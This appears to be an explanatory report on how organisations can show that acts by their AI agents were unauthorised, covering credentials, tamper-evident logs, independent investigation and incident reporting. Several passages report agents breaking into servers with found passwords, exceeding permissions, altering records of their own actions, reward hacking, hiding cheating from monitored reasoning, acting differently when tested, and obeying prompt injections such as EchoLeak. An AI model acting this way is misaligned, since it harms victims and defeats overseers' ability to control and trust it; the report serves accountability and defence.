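Birch has supplied the school for years and does not check credentials. It invoices the school at the end of each month, so no payment firm checks the order either, and Birch ships all 18 cartridges.

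The school's evidence now depends on what the agent sent. If the agent attached the credential and Birch's system filed it unread, Birch has its own copy of a record, signed before the order, that shows the $200 limit. Birch is then in much the same position as a customer who ignores a clear notice beside a chat window. The school has a strong case for refusing to pay if it promptly returns the cartridges.

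But if the agent logged in with the school's saved password and didn't attach the credential, Birch saw an ordinary order from a regular customer. The credential in the school's files proves what the school allowed, but it gave Birch no reason to doubt the order. The school will probably have to pay. It could have avoided this by deleting the saved password and telling Birch beforehand to reject any agent's order without a credential.

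Now suppose the cartridge agent never tried the bulk offer. At 2 p.m. it orders three cartridges from Alder for $150, but they fit a different printer. Alder is a permitted seller, the amount is within the limit and the credential is still valid, so Alder accepts the order. The manager's original request named the right printer, but Alder never saw it. As far as Alder could tell, the school had authorised the purchase, so the school has to rely on Alder's returns policy. It could still use the request to complain to the company that supplied the agent.

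A list of permitted product numbers in the credential would have prevented this mistake, but someone at the school would have had to look them up, which is part of the work the school wanted the agent to do.

The credential also can't show why the cartridge agent tried to buy 18 cartridges. Only records of the agent's instructions could show whether someone told it to.

### What have the proposals achieved so far?

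South finds that existing OAuth standards work well when an agent uses several tools within one organisation, but may be inadequate when it works across organisations or without a user present. This gap is serious for disavowal because the other party is always an outsider.

AP2 addresses dealings between separate companies. Its developers released version 0.2 with sample code in April 2026, and further work on the standard has moved to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) analysed this version's security in *Beyond the Mandate*. They could not find a complete public deployment, so they built a test system. They identified 48 threats, rated eight as high risk in at least one arrangement of the software, and demonstrated attacks covering all eight, along with defences.

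The main finding of *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) is that a valid signature does not show that an order reflects what the user wanted. An attacker who can mislead the agent before it signs does not need to forge anything. For example, a false product description might lead the cartridge agent to buy the wrong cartridges with a valid mandate. The paper also reports that version 0.2 did not enforce limits on payees, which would weaken the school's list of permitted sellers. These findings come from a test system and sample code, so they do not show how often real purchases would go wrong.

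Zhou and Zhang's survey describes newer research systems that address some of the remaining problems. One ties each credential to a specific action. Another keeps the user's passwords from the agent by giving them to an intermediary, which carries out only the operation the user approved. A third records what an agent has already done and blocks forbidden combinations of actions. For example, a school might reasonably let its agent read the list of pupils and email sellers, but would not want it to email the list to a seller. The system can block this only if somebody thought to forbid the combination.

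*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding fingerprints of an agent's model and usual behaviour, so that a seller could notice if someone had secretly replaced the software behind a credential. It supports this design with mathematical proofs that depend on stated assumptions. One threat it lists is an owner who refuses to accept responsibility for an agent's actions. Credentials make this harder, because a principal that has signed one will struggle to deny later that the agent was its own, but they still help an honest principal to disavow an act.

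Arbel and colleagues go furthest by proposing a new kind of company that AI systems would run and identifiable humans would own. Every action on the company's behalf would need the company's digital certificate, and the AI in charge could give its subordinates limited permissions. The law would not treat an action without the certificate as the company's. This rule would settle many contract disputes. It seems much less suitable for harm to strangers, because an owner could escape responsibility for a break-in by making sure the agent never used the certificate. Arbel and colleagues do not expect voluntary adoption to be enough and discuss legal mandates.

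### What can a credential not limit?

Software can easily check whether a $150 purchase is within a $200 limit, but not whether the purchase suits a school's purpose. South and colleagues distinguish limits on resources, such as the folders and websites an agent may use, from limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report". They recommend relying mainly on resource limits, because ordinary software can enforce them even if someone tricks the agent.

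People usually think in terms of tasks, so South and colleagues suggest that an AI model translate a user's instructions into precise rules for the user to review. For example, a user might let an agent use all of a project's folders except those with financial records. The model would list the permitted and forbidden folders, and the user would correct the list. This is useful, but the user may overlook a mistake in a long list, and the list may not cover financial folders added later.

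Permission for one step doesn't imply permission for the next. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an assistant that prepares a report from approved records may be allowed to read them but not to send them to an outside company for processing. If the credential covers only reading, someone still has to check what the agent does with the information.

A more basic problem is that an agent may act without using its own credential. If the market-research company had given its agent a credential for the ministry's public pages only, that would not have stopped the break-in, because the ministry's server required a password and the agent had found one.

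The company could still show the ministry that it had signed a narrow credential before the login. But this is hardly better evidence than the disavowal letter, because a company that wanted the negotiating drafts would have lost almost nothing by signing the same credential. Blocking the agent from entering any password the company had not supplied would have been better evidence, since that would have stopped the agent from getting the drafts.

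Agents that operate websites through a browser, clicking and typing as a person would, cause similar difficulties. South notes that they bypass the controls that services place on software access, and that a website can hardly tell them from their users. The proposed Web Bot Auth would let such an agent sign its requests, so the website could identify the platform behind it. The ministry could then have contacted the right company sooner. But the signature would not show what the agent was allowed to do, and a company with something to hide could leave it out.

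Very broad permissions create the opposite problem, because the principal can disown few of the agent's acts. If the school had let its buying agent purchase "anything useful" with no spending limit, the school would have no grounds to refuse to pay for the 18 cartridges.

### How narrow should the limits be?

Narrower limits make an agent less useful, because it has to stop and ask more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the school's agent makes 100 purchases a month, of which ten cost more than $200 and two of those more than $500. If the school lowers the limit for each order from $500 to $200, a person has to approve eight more purchases a month. At ten minutes each and $30 an hour, this costs $40 a month. The most the school can lose on one unapproved order falls by $300. If bad orders tend to use up the whole limit, the lower limit saves more than it costs as long as they happen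 more than once every seven and a half months.

Requiring approval works only if people read what they approve. South describes a marketing analyst who tells an agent to reallocate an advertising budget. The agent might make hundreds of changes within seconds, and if each one needed approval, the analyst would soon approve them without reading them. That would reduce safety and weaken any later disavowal. If the school's manager clicks "approve" on the $900 order without looking, she can no longer say that nobody approved it.

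It is better to let software enforce routine limits and ask a person only about unusual actions. In Blackburn and colleagues' design, an agent can pay known suppliers on its own within its limits. A person must approve the exact transaction if the payee is new, the amount is larger or the payment is irreversible.

The school already knows its budget, its usual sellers and the date of the fair, so putting these limits in the credential takes little effort and rarely gets in the agent's way. Specifying product numbers takes more work and stops the agent from choosing a cheaper substitute. For most purchases, the school should probably set tight limits on money, sellers and time, and accept that it will sometimes have to return the wrong cartridges. An agent that could order dangerous chemicals for the science fair should also be limited to a list of permitted products.

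Outsiders can also limit what an agent can do by refusing to deal with it. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses an economic model to compare three rules for agents that operate a user's account on an online platform. If platforms can exclude any agent, users and developers have little reason to invest in agents that they may suddenly be unable to use. If platforms must accept every agent that a user authorises, developers will spend too little on safety, because other people bear some of the harm. The paper favours a third rule, under which platforms must accept agents that meet a certified standard but may refuse the rest. The standard would require, among other things, that the user has authorised the agent and can withdraw its authority, and that others can audit what it does.

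In the simulations, this compromise wastes less value than either extreme, but the numbers are illustrative and were not estimated from real disputes. The reasoning is still plausible. A narrow, readable credential may stop the school's buying agent from making some useful purchases, but it may also get the agent into shops that would otherwise block it.

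## What evidence can show that nobody ordered the act?

A credential shows what a principal allowed its agent to do, but a principal that disavows an act also has to show that nobody told the agent to do it. This is hard to prove because an order that was never given leaves no message or witness to produce. The market-research company also controls most of the places where an order would appear, so the trade ministry may suspect it of removing one.

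The company can show at most that someone searched wherever an order was likely to leave a trace and found none. The value of this evidence depends on how likely the search was to find a real order. If the ministry starts, as before, with a 30% suspicion that someone ordered the login, finding nothing lowers the suspicion to about 26% when the search would have found only 20% of real orders. It lowers the suspicion to about 15% when the search would have found 60% of them, and to about 4% when it would have found 90%. The company should therefore open several kinds of records, because an order missing from one may appear in another.

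### What would an inspector look at?

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what investigators need to find out why an agent caused harm: logs of the agent's activity, documents about the system and details of its tools. The table applies this list to the ministry's question and adds network traffic and staff messages.

| Record | What it can show | What it can miss |
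|---|---|---|
| The analyst's request | Whether the analyst asked for the login | Requests made through another account |
| The system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) and its earlier versions | Whether the company encouraged the agent to use any password it found | Habits the model acquired in training |
| Training goals and data | Whether training rewarded getting around obstacles | Whether anybody intended this |
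| Tool calls | What the agent did, in what order and with which password | Why it did so |
| Network traffic | Which servers it reached and where it sent data | The content of encrypted messages |
| Staff messages | Whether managers wanted the drafts or knew about earlier break-ins | Conversations in person |

Inspectors need the earlier versions of the system prompt because a small edit can change an agent's behaviour, and the company can later undo the edit. Ezell and colleagues give the example of xAI's chatbot Grok. In May 2025, a change to its system prompt led Grok to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

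The log should record which identity the agent used for each tool call. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) explains that this helps investigators tell whether an incident came from poor identity management or from an agent getting around access controls. If the company had given the agent the ministry's password, the company's disavowal would fail. If the log shows that the agent found the password in a public code repository at 9:40 p.m., the ministry can check the repository to confirm that the password was there.

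Many agents also write out their reasoning before they act. If the agent wrote that it needed the figures by morning and never mentioned the drafts, this supports the company's account. But Ezell and colleagues warn that the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. A model penalised in training for writing about cheating can also stop writing about it but keep cheating. The ministry can use the reasoning to decide where to look next, but shouldn't accept it as proof.

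The records may no longer exist when the ministry asks for them. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and normally stored nothing under its agreements with some approved customers. If the ministry noticed the login after six weeks, a company that relied on its supplier's records might have nothing to show. A speaker's abstract from a workshop, published by NIST (2026), lists prompt logs among the records that organisations should set up before an incident. ExecutiveGov reports that workshop participants also recommended contracts that give customers audit rights and require suppliers to provide evidence.

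### How does a tamper-evident log work?

Even complete records are weak evidence if the company could have edited them after the ministry complained. A tamper-evident log makes such edits detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing a single letter gives a different fingerprint, and it is practically impossible to find another text with the same one. The recording software calculates each fingerprint from the new entry and the fingerprint before it:

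new fingerprint = *H*(new entry, previous fingerprint).

Suppose the company is guilty, and the analyst asked the agent for the permit table "and the negotiating drafts". Every hour, on the hour, the company's software sends the latest fingerprint to an outside timestamping service. The next day, after the ministry complains, a manager deletes the words about the drafts and recalculates every fingerprint. The fingerprints shown in the table are invented, and real ones are much longer.

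| Time | Entry | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:05 p.m. | The analyst makes the request | 4b1e | 90c7 |
| 9:40 p.m. | The agent finds the password | d27a | 15fe |
| 9:47 p.m. | The agent logs in | 83f0 | e6b4 |
| 9:58 p.m. | The agent copies the files | 5ac9 | 2d71 |

The manager changed only the first entry, but every later fingerprint changed too. The outside service received 5ac9 at 10 p.m., but the log now ends in 2d71, so an investigator can see that someone altered it.

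Without the outside service, the manager could hand over the edited log and nobody could detect the change, because the log's fingerprints are consistent with one another. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that outsiders still have to trust the operator if all they have is the operator's own append-only log. The interval between fingerprints sent to the service also matters, because if the manager had made the edit at 6:30 p.m., the fingerprint sent at 7 p.m. would have matched the edited log.

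The method proves that nobody changed an entry after the company lodged the fingerprint that covers it. It does not prove that the entry was true or that the software recorded everything. The manager could have ordered the break-in in person, or the analyst could have used a second connection that bypassed the log. A tamper-evident log therefore reveals a company's later attempt to hide a recorded order, but a company that planned from the start to disavow the act can keep the order out of the log.

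*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype that records, for each action by an AI agent, what the agent proposed, which automatic checks and human approvals followed, which command ran and what changed. It also records the sources the agent had read, the software versions and who delegated the task. By design, it omits the agent's written reasoning, partly because developers' contracts may forbid customers to log it.

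The prototype groups actions into batches and records one fingerprint per batch on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company can rewrite. This also makes it harder for a company to keep both a true log and a doctored one and choose between them later. If the company records two different fingerprints for the same batch, everyone can see both, and the second counts as evidence of misconduct. In tests, mostly on artificial workloads, the system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and duplicate history. Recording the fingerprints for 100,000 actions cost $2.30.

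Bindschaedler and colleagues say they do not guarantee that every action reaches the recorder. They also concede that a blockchain is unnecessary if the parties have already agreed on an auditor or a timestamping service. The company and the ministry had agreed on nothing before the login, so a public ledger could be worth the trouble for them.

The techniques behind these logs are well established, and public logs of this type already record the certificates that identify secure websites. Using such logs for AI agents is much newer. NIST plans to examine how its logging guidance should change for AI incidents, but it has set no deadline, according to MeriTalk.

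The company must also keep the log out of the agent's reach. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents have sometimes altered records of their own actions. A chain of fingerprints does not help if the agent can log one command and run another. A separate machine should therefore record the commands as they pass to the agent's tools, and the agent should have no password for that machine.

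### Which records are outside the principal's control?

The ministry's own server logs may have recorded when the agent logged in, from which address and with whose password, and which files it opened. If the agent copied the permit records but never opened the drafts stored beside them, this is good evidence for the company, because a spy would have wanted the drafts and the company could not have edited the ministry's logs.

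Outside logs also help test whether the company's log is complete. If the ministry recorded 40 requests from the company's address and the company's log contains only 31, the company has to explain the other nine. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) recommends that both the company deploying an agent and the businesses providing its tools keep logs. For the login, those businesses could include the host of the code repository and the company's email provider.

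Ordinary server logging is much more mature than logging for AI agents. NIST has long had guidance on it, and organisations routinely use server logs to investigate security incidents. The AI platform Hugging Face reconstructed roughly 17,600 automated actions after a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. But many organisations keep poor logs, and even excellent ones cover only the victim's own network. The ministry can learn what the agent did on its server, but not what the analyst typed. The ministry might also exaggerate the intrusion to gain an advantage in the trade talks, so the company has reason to ask for the ministry's log to be tamper-evident too.

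Hardware attestation can help show that the company's log of requests to the agent is complete. A chip in the company's server calculates a fingerprint of the software as it starts and signs it with a secret key stored in the hardware. The ministry can then compare this fingerprint with that of a published program. If that program records every request before passing it to the agent, a match supports the claim that the log is complete for that server. The match doesn't cover the company's other servers, and someone still has to check that the published program does what the company claims.

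Attestation chips are common in laptops and cloud servers, but using them to prove to an outsider what instructions an AI agent received is still experimental. Researchers with physical access to machines have extracted the secret keys from some attestation systems, which is a serious weakness when the company under suspicion owns the machine. The evidence is stronger if the company rents the server from a cloud provider that has no stake in the dispute.

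### Who should investigate, and with what access?

The company will not want to show its clients' requests to the ministry. The ministry will not want the company's staff to study its server, and neither side will trust a report by the other. An independent investigator can examine both sides' records in confidence and publish only the findings.

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, has proposed independent investigations of serious incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. The interviews matter most for a disavowal because they are the main way to discover an unwritten order. The investigator could ask the analyst and the manager separately what each of them expected the agent to do about the twelfth country. They will find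 it harder to agree on details if they invented their story than if they are remembering the same evening.

The training data may be the hardest evidence to obtain, because the company probably rents its model from a developer. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which teams tried to find a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. A company can show an investigator the instructions it gave, but without the developer's help it cannot rule out that the model had a tendency to break in.

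Investigators can protect secrets by working at the company's offices and taking away only their notes. They can also sort the evidence by sensitivity. METR (2026) uses four levels for its own work, from published data to highly sensitive information such as training methods and internal incidents.

Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each logged action with its own key, so a company can reveal three actions out of a thousand without exposing the rest. The investigator should choose the three, since a guilty company would choose harmless ones. The prototype leaves the time and tool name of every action readable, so the investigator can see when the agent used a password and then request the details of those actions.

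The company will also want to remove secrets from the final report, and it could use that as an excuse to remove damaging parts. When Wijk and colleagues investigated the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could delete non-public information from their report. In return, the investigators published a statement on whether OpenAI had removed anything else important to their conclusions. This compromise is sensible because readers can at least tell when the company has hidden something important.

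Choosing the investigator is harder when governments are involved. According to ExecutiveGov, US senator Edward Markey proposed a five-member federal board in September 2026 to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging AI risks. Such a board might satisfy an American victim, but the ministry probably wouldn't trust investigators appointed by the government it is negotiating with. It would do better to insist on an investigator both sides approve.

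METR acknowledges that a full investigation can take weeks or months, but the ministry may have to decide how to respond within days. METR suggests a narrower first inquiry to establish the basic facts. For the login, that inquiry could cover the analyst's request, the system prompt and the source of the password, and leave the training data until later.

### Did an attacker mislead the agent?

The company may find that the agent logged in because of a command hidden on a web page. To support this, it needs a copy of the page as the agent read it, and a log showing that the agent changed course soon afterwards. Public reports rarely contain this much evidence. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private data by emailing hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed it, but the public advisories omitted the details needed to explain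 why the assistant had obeyed.

A copy of the page shows what the agent read, but not who wrote it. A guilty company could put the command on a page it secretly controls, send its agent there and claim to be the victim. The investigator should find out who owned the page, when the command appeared and whether other companies' agents also read it. If the page had been misleading other companies' agents for a month, the company's explanation is much more plausible than if the command appeared an hour before the login and disappeared an hour later.

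### Did training reward the act?

An agent may also break in because of reward hacking, in which a model learns during training to earn rewards in ways its developers did not intend. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes this as a common problem. The company's inquiry found evidence of an unintended effect of its training, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

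Investigators can search the training records for earlier cases in which the model gained a reward by using a password it had found. METR also suggests retraining the model without parts of the training data and seeing how it behaves. This gives strong evidence but is expensive.

A cheaper test is to give the agent the recorded request many times, since it may act differently each time. Suppose the investigator builds a copy of the ministry's server, leaves a password where the agent can find it, and runs the request 200 times. If the agent logs in during 30 of the runs, the recorded request is enough to explain what happened. If it never logs in, the true rate of logging in is probably below 1.5%, and the investigator should check whether an instruction is missing from the log.

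Zero logins would not prove that someone gave an order, because a company that runs its agent thousands of times will sometimes see very rare behaviour. Rao and colleagues also note that some models have detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently in ordinary use.

A result of 30 logins would support the company's claim that nobody ordered the login, but it would also show that the company could have discovered the danger with an afternoon of testing.

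### What if the principal only hinted?

A principal is hardest to catch when it sets a vague goal and hopes the agent will break the rules to reach it. It can disclose all its records, because they contain no order to break the rules.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested how people behave when they can give instructions of this kind. They showed 597 Americans ten die rolls and paid them one cent for each point reported. The rolls totalled 35, but a participant who reported ten sixes earned 60 cents. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a simple program to do it.

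| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each number | 95% |
| A program following rules | Chose what it should report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Chose honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest examples | About 50% |
| A program with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

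To cheat with rules, a participant had to state the lie, for example by telling the program to report every two as a six. With the dial, the participant only had to ask for profit. A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate, and those who did behaved in much the same way.

The difference may be somewhat exaggerated, because participants with the dial counted as honest only if they chose the most accurate of its seven settings, and as partial cheats if they were one notch off. But Köbis and colleagues report that the main findings also held when they compared the reported rolls instead. The stakes were only a few cents, so the percentages should not be applied directly to trade negotiations.

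The results suggest that the ministry should consider how the company gives instructions before it draws conclusions from a log that contains no order. If staff write detailed rules, a dishonest employee would probably have to put the order in writing, so its absence is some evidence that nobody gave it. If staff only set targets such as "complete every table", guilty and innocent companies alike would have logs with no order in them.

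In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, as the analyst did. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes one who told the agent to do what it thought was right, then added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". The participants classified about 25% of their own instructions as requests to cheat, while independent readers classified 40% that way. The figures may differ because some participants were unwilling to admit what they meant, or because some readers saw hints that nobody intended. An investigator who reads the analyst's request faces the same uncertainty and should ask more than one person to judge it.

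The participants did not request significantly more cheating from AI agents than from human ones, but the AI agents complied more often. Across this study and a similar one about evading tax, human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though they were paid to comply. AI agents carried out about 95% of them in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. The models dated from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. Still, a manager who hints at a break-in may run less risk of a refusal or a witness with an AI agent than with an employee.

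Köbis and colleagues also tried to stop the AI agents from cheating. General reminders about honesty had little effect on three of the four models in the die-roll task. An explicit prohibition of the specific act, added at the end of the participant's instructions, was the most effective measure. A log showing that every request to the company's agent ended with "You may not use any password we have not given you" would therefore support the company's disavowal, though less than software that blocked such passwords would.

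The investigator should also ask why the company chose this agent. In another of the experiments, participants who could see how agents had reported earlier rolls preferred the dishonest ones. A company might similarly test two agents and buy the one that completes more tables, without asking how it does so. The company's test results and purchasing records may then be more informative than its instructions, especially if they show that managers knew the agent used other people's passwords.

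## Whom must the principal tell, how fast, and through what channel?

A principal can tell the victim about an unauthorised act within hours, though investigating it may take weeks. If the market-research company reports the login before the ministry notices it, the ministry can't easily dismiss the report as an excuse, because nobody has accused the company yet.

A company that ordered the login would have a strong reason to keep quiet. The negotiating drafts are most valuable while the ministry thinks they are secret, because it can change its position once it knows someone has read them. By reporting early, a guilty company would lose much of the advantage it broke in to get. An innocent company has no such advantage to lose, though it may face embarrassment and a bill.

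Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 companies' agents log in to ministries' servers, and that 300 of the companies ordered the login. All the guilty companies know about it, but only six report it before the ministry finds it, perhaps because those six expect it to be found anyway. Of the 700 innocent companies, 350 discover the login before the ministry does, and 280 of those report it. As before, 95% of guilty companies and all innocent ones disavow the act once the ministry complains.

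| What the ministry knows | Deliberate acts | Unordered acts | Chance that the act was deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company reported the login first | 6 | 280 | about 2% |
| The ministry found the login first | 294 | 420 | about 41% |
| The ministry found it first, and the company then disavowed it | about 279 | 420 | about 40% |

In this example, an early report lowers the ministry's suspicion about as much as opening the records did. Silence raises it from 30% to 41%, which is unfair to the 350 innocent companies that said nothing because they hadn't noticed anything. A company can avoid this only by watching its agents closely. The ministry noticed the login the next day, so the company had one night to find it first. It would have needed an alarm that alerted someone overnight when the agent used a password the company had not supplied.

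An early report is less persuasive if a guilty company would have lost little by making it. A guilty company loses almost nothing by reporting the day after the trade talks end, because it has already used the drafts. Similarly, if the ministry disables the stolen password at 8 a.m. and the company reports the break-in at 8:30, the ministry may suspect that a failed login prompted the report. The company would then need to show when its staff first learned of the break-in, for example with a timestamped alarm from the night before.

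Speed matters for a different reason when the damage is obvious. The port knows immediately that its server is down, but it may not know that the neighbouring army's agent caused the outage. If the army says nothing for a week, the port's government may blame and punish somebody else.

### Why principals wait

The victim can use the principal's first report as an admission, and anyone else can check later statements against it. Legal 500's *The Cyber Crossfire* (2026) warns companies that they must often deal with investigators, regulators and the police before they fully understand a cyber incident. In the United States, congressional committees may then compare what the company told each of these bodies. Congress generally maintains that common-law privileges, such as the confidentiality of legal advice, do not limit its power to obtain information. A lawyer who has seen this happen will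 probably advise the company to write as little as possible.

Managers also have personal reasons to wait, since the person who decides whether to report may be the one who approved the agent's settings.

Incomplete facts are a better reason for delay. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation by an industry body for AI developers, advises against reporting deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. Developers have an interest in longer deadlines, but the concern is reasonable. If the company tells the ministry on Tuesday that one copy of its agent logged in, and finds on Thursday that three copies did, the ministry may think the company lied.

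The company can avoid most of this problem by sending a short notice first and a full report later. The notice might read: "Our agent logged in to your server at 9:47 last night with an employee's password, which it found in a public code repository. Please change the password. We have stopped the agent and are checking its other copies. We do not yet know which files it opened or whether anyone here asked it to log in."

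The company's lawyers will resist the last sentence, but it protects the later disavowal. The company can't honestly say that nobody ordered an act until it has read the logs and questioned the staff. If it disavows the login at once and an order turns up a week later, people will doubt even its true statements.

Governments can also make reporting less risky. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual* (2026) describes a rule that information an organisation volunteers to the agency about a cyber incident cannot be used for regulatory purposes. This should encourage innocent companies to report without attracting many guilty ones, because a company that was spying would still reveal its secret by reporting. But the rule protects what a company tells the agency, so it may not cover the company's separate letter to the ministry.

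### What the October 2026 practices cover

The most detailed American advice on these questions is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published on 16 October. Its ten voluntary practices for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, are primarily for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but they may also apply to businesses that use such agents. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on securing sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test models.

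A control incident is a significant uninstructed act by an AI agent that breaches its operator's limits. These limits may define the agent's task or keep humans in charge. They can be explicit or implicit, so the operator need not have foreseen and forbidden the particular act. The incident can happen in development, testing or ordinary use, and it need not affect an outsider. The agencies' examples include hacking, as well as unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and movements of physical machinery.

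The company's login would qualify as a control incident if it was significant and nobody directed it. The definition excludes acts that the operator ordered, so calling an act a control incident amounts to disavowing it. A company that uses the label before checking its records makes a claim it may not be able to support.

The definition also excludes acts directed by an attacker, whether through a prompt injection or, as NIST, NSA and CISA add, through a deliberately sabotaged model. The distinction is useful to engineers, because an agent that follows an attacker's instructions needs different repairs from one that breaks into a system unprompted. It matters much less to the ministry, whose files have been copied either way. The company may also need days to find out whether a web page misled its agent, so it should notify the ministry before deciding which category applies.

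The NSA (2026) press release describes control incidents more loosely, as significant actions with real-world impacts that are outside the user's intent. That description could easily include a prompt injection but might exclude a serious breach of the operator's controls inside a test environment. A company writing a contract or an incident policy should use the definition in the practices themselves.

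A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If the company's network had blocked the agent as it tried to use the stolen password, that would probably be a near-miss. The ministry would have lost nothing but would still benefit from learning that the password was public. Sending such warnings when the company has nothing to excuse also gives the ministry some reason to believe the company later.

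### Stopping, preserving, notifying and restarting

The agencies recommend that operators prepare for incidents by giving an agent only the access its task requires, setting up a quick way to stop it, and practising their response in drills. Operators should also create a channel for outsiders to report incidents. Without one, the ministry's security staff might send their complaint to the market-research company's sales department while the agent keeps working.

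The table combines the main later steps, as National Law Review summarises them, with what the market-research company could do.

| Step | What the practices recommend | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Shut down the affected activity automatically, pause similar agents and revoke any credentials the agent reached | Stop every copy of the agent, not only the one that logged in |
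| Preserve evidence | Keep the model, its environment, timestamped logs and any actions that the controls rejected | Save everything before engineers start repairs |
| Notify | Tell affected parties, including those whose systems were not the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with their responders | Write to the ministry, and to anyone whose server the agent passed through on the way |
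| Restart | Rebuild from verified copies, test the monitors and shutdown controls, and check that the new controls would have caught the incident | Repeat the original request in a copy of the ministry's server and see whether the block works |

The first step needs to be automated. Participants in a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. If the company waits until morning for a manager to approve the shutdown, the agent's other copies have all night to find passwords of their own.

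Preserving evidence is hard for a company that rents its model, because the supplier holds the model and may replace it at any time. The company should have a contract that requires the supplier to keep the relevant version. It also has to keep the ministry's files as evidence of what the agent took, though the ministry will want them deleted. An investigator whom both sides trust could hold an encrypted copy, which would largely satisfy both.

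The agencies want the key facts verified by people and cross-checked by models from outside the original model's family. A model from the same family might share the fault that caused the incident, or fail to detect that the behaviour was wrong.

If an incident happens during training, penalising the model for acts that a monitor catches may only teach it to hide them. The practices therefore recommend "training-safe recovery", repairing the problem without reinforcing the behaviour or making it harder to detect.

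Before restarting the agent, the operator should record its decision and the remaining risk it has accepted. If the agent logs in again, this record could hurt the operator by showing that managers knew it might. The record could also help by showing that they tested a serious repair first, and without it the ministry would be left to assume the worst.

The agencies also invite operators to send details of incidents and near-misses to NIST and the National Security Agency, after making any reports the law requires. If the company were American and its transcripts included the ministry's drafts for trade talks with the United States, a voluntary report to the NSA would give those drafts to the US government. The company should remove the copied files first and tell the ministry exactly what it is sending.

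### Do the practices neglect the victims?

The practices create no legal duty, so the ministry could not enforce them if the company decided to wait. But National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. That seems plausible, since courts often consider published standards when deciding whether someone was careless, although a company that departs from a voluntary standard is not automatically at fault.

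TechRadar complains that the document is written for organisations that train or test agents, while the victims of the 2026 incidents were doing neither when the agents reached them. One practice is for the developer to revoke stolen credentials "under the organization's control". In our case the password belongs to the ministry, so only the ministry can change it. The ministry must also look for anything the agent left behind, such as a new account that would let it back in.

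Late notice makes this work harder. Many organisations keep their logs for 90 days, and in 2026 some victims waited almost that long or longer to hear from a developer. By then the ministry may have lost the records that would show what the agent did and could best support the company's disavowal.

The criticism is fair about the intended audience, but the practices do recommend notifying affected outsiders, sharing transcripts with them and creating a channel to receive their reports. Their main weakness is that the company decides whether to do any of this. A large customer can fix this by writing notification terms into its contract with an AI supplier, as TechRadar recommends, but the ministry had no contract with the company before the agent arrived.

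Victims also need reports that they can compare. Eurasia Review proposes a short standard record for serious incidents and near-misses. It would list the agent's original task and tools, what the agent did beyond that task, the evidence, any effects on outsiders, how the operator contained the incident, and the conditions for restarting. It would also separate observations from guesses about the agent's intent. This is a good rule for disavowals too, because the ministry can check whether the agent opened 312 permit files and no drafts, but the claim that it "was only trying to finish the table" is a theory.

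Such reports cost money, and small companies may struggle to produce them. A simple template would help. Letting companies keep technical details confidential would also help, since a public report explaining exactly how the agent got in could help someone else repeat the break-in.

### Which laws require a report?

Three laws impose duties on the developers of the most advanced models: California's SB 53, in force since January 2026; New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027; and the European Union's AI Act. The EU duty in the table applies to general-purpose models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, usually those trained with the most computing power.

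| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who is told | Must a foreign victim be told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control of a model, or from theft of or tampering with it; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, an appropriate authority such as the police | No |
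| RAISE Act | Largely the same kinds of incident | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | No |
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |

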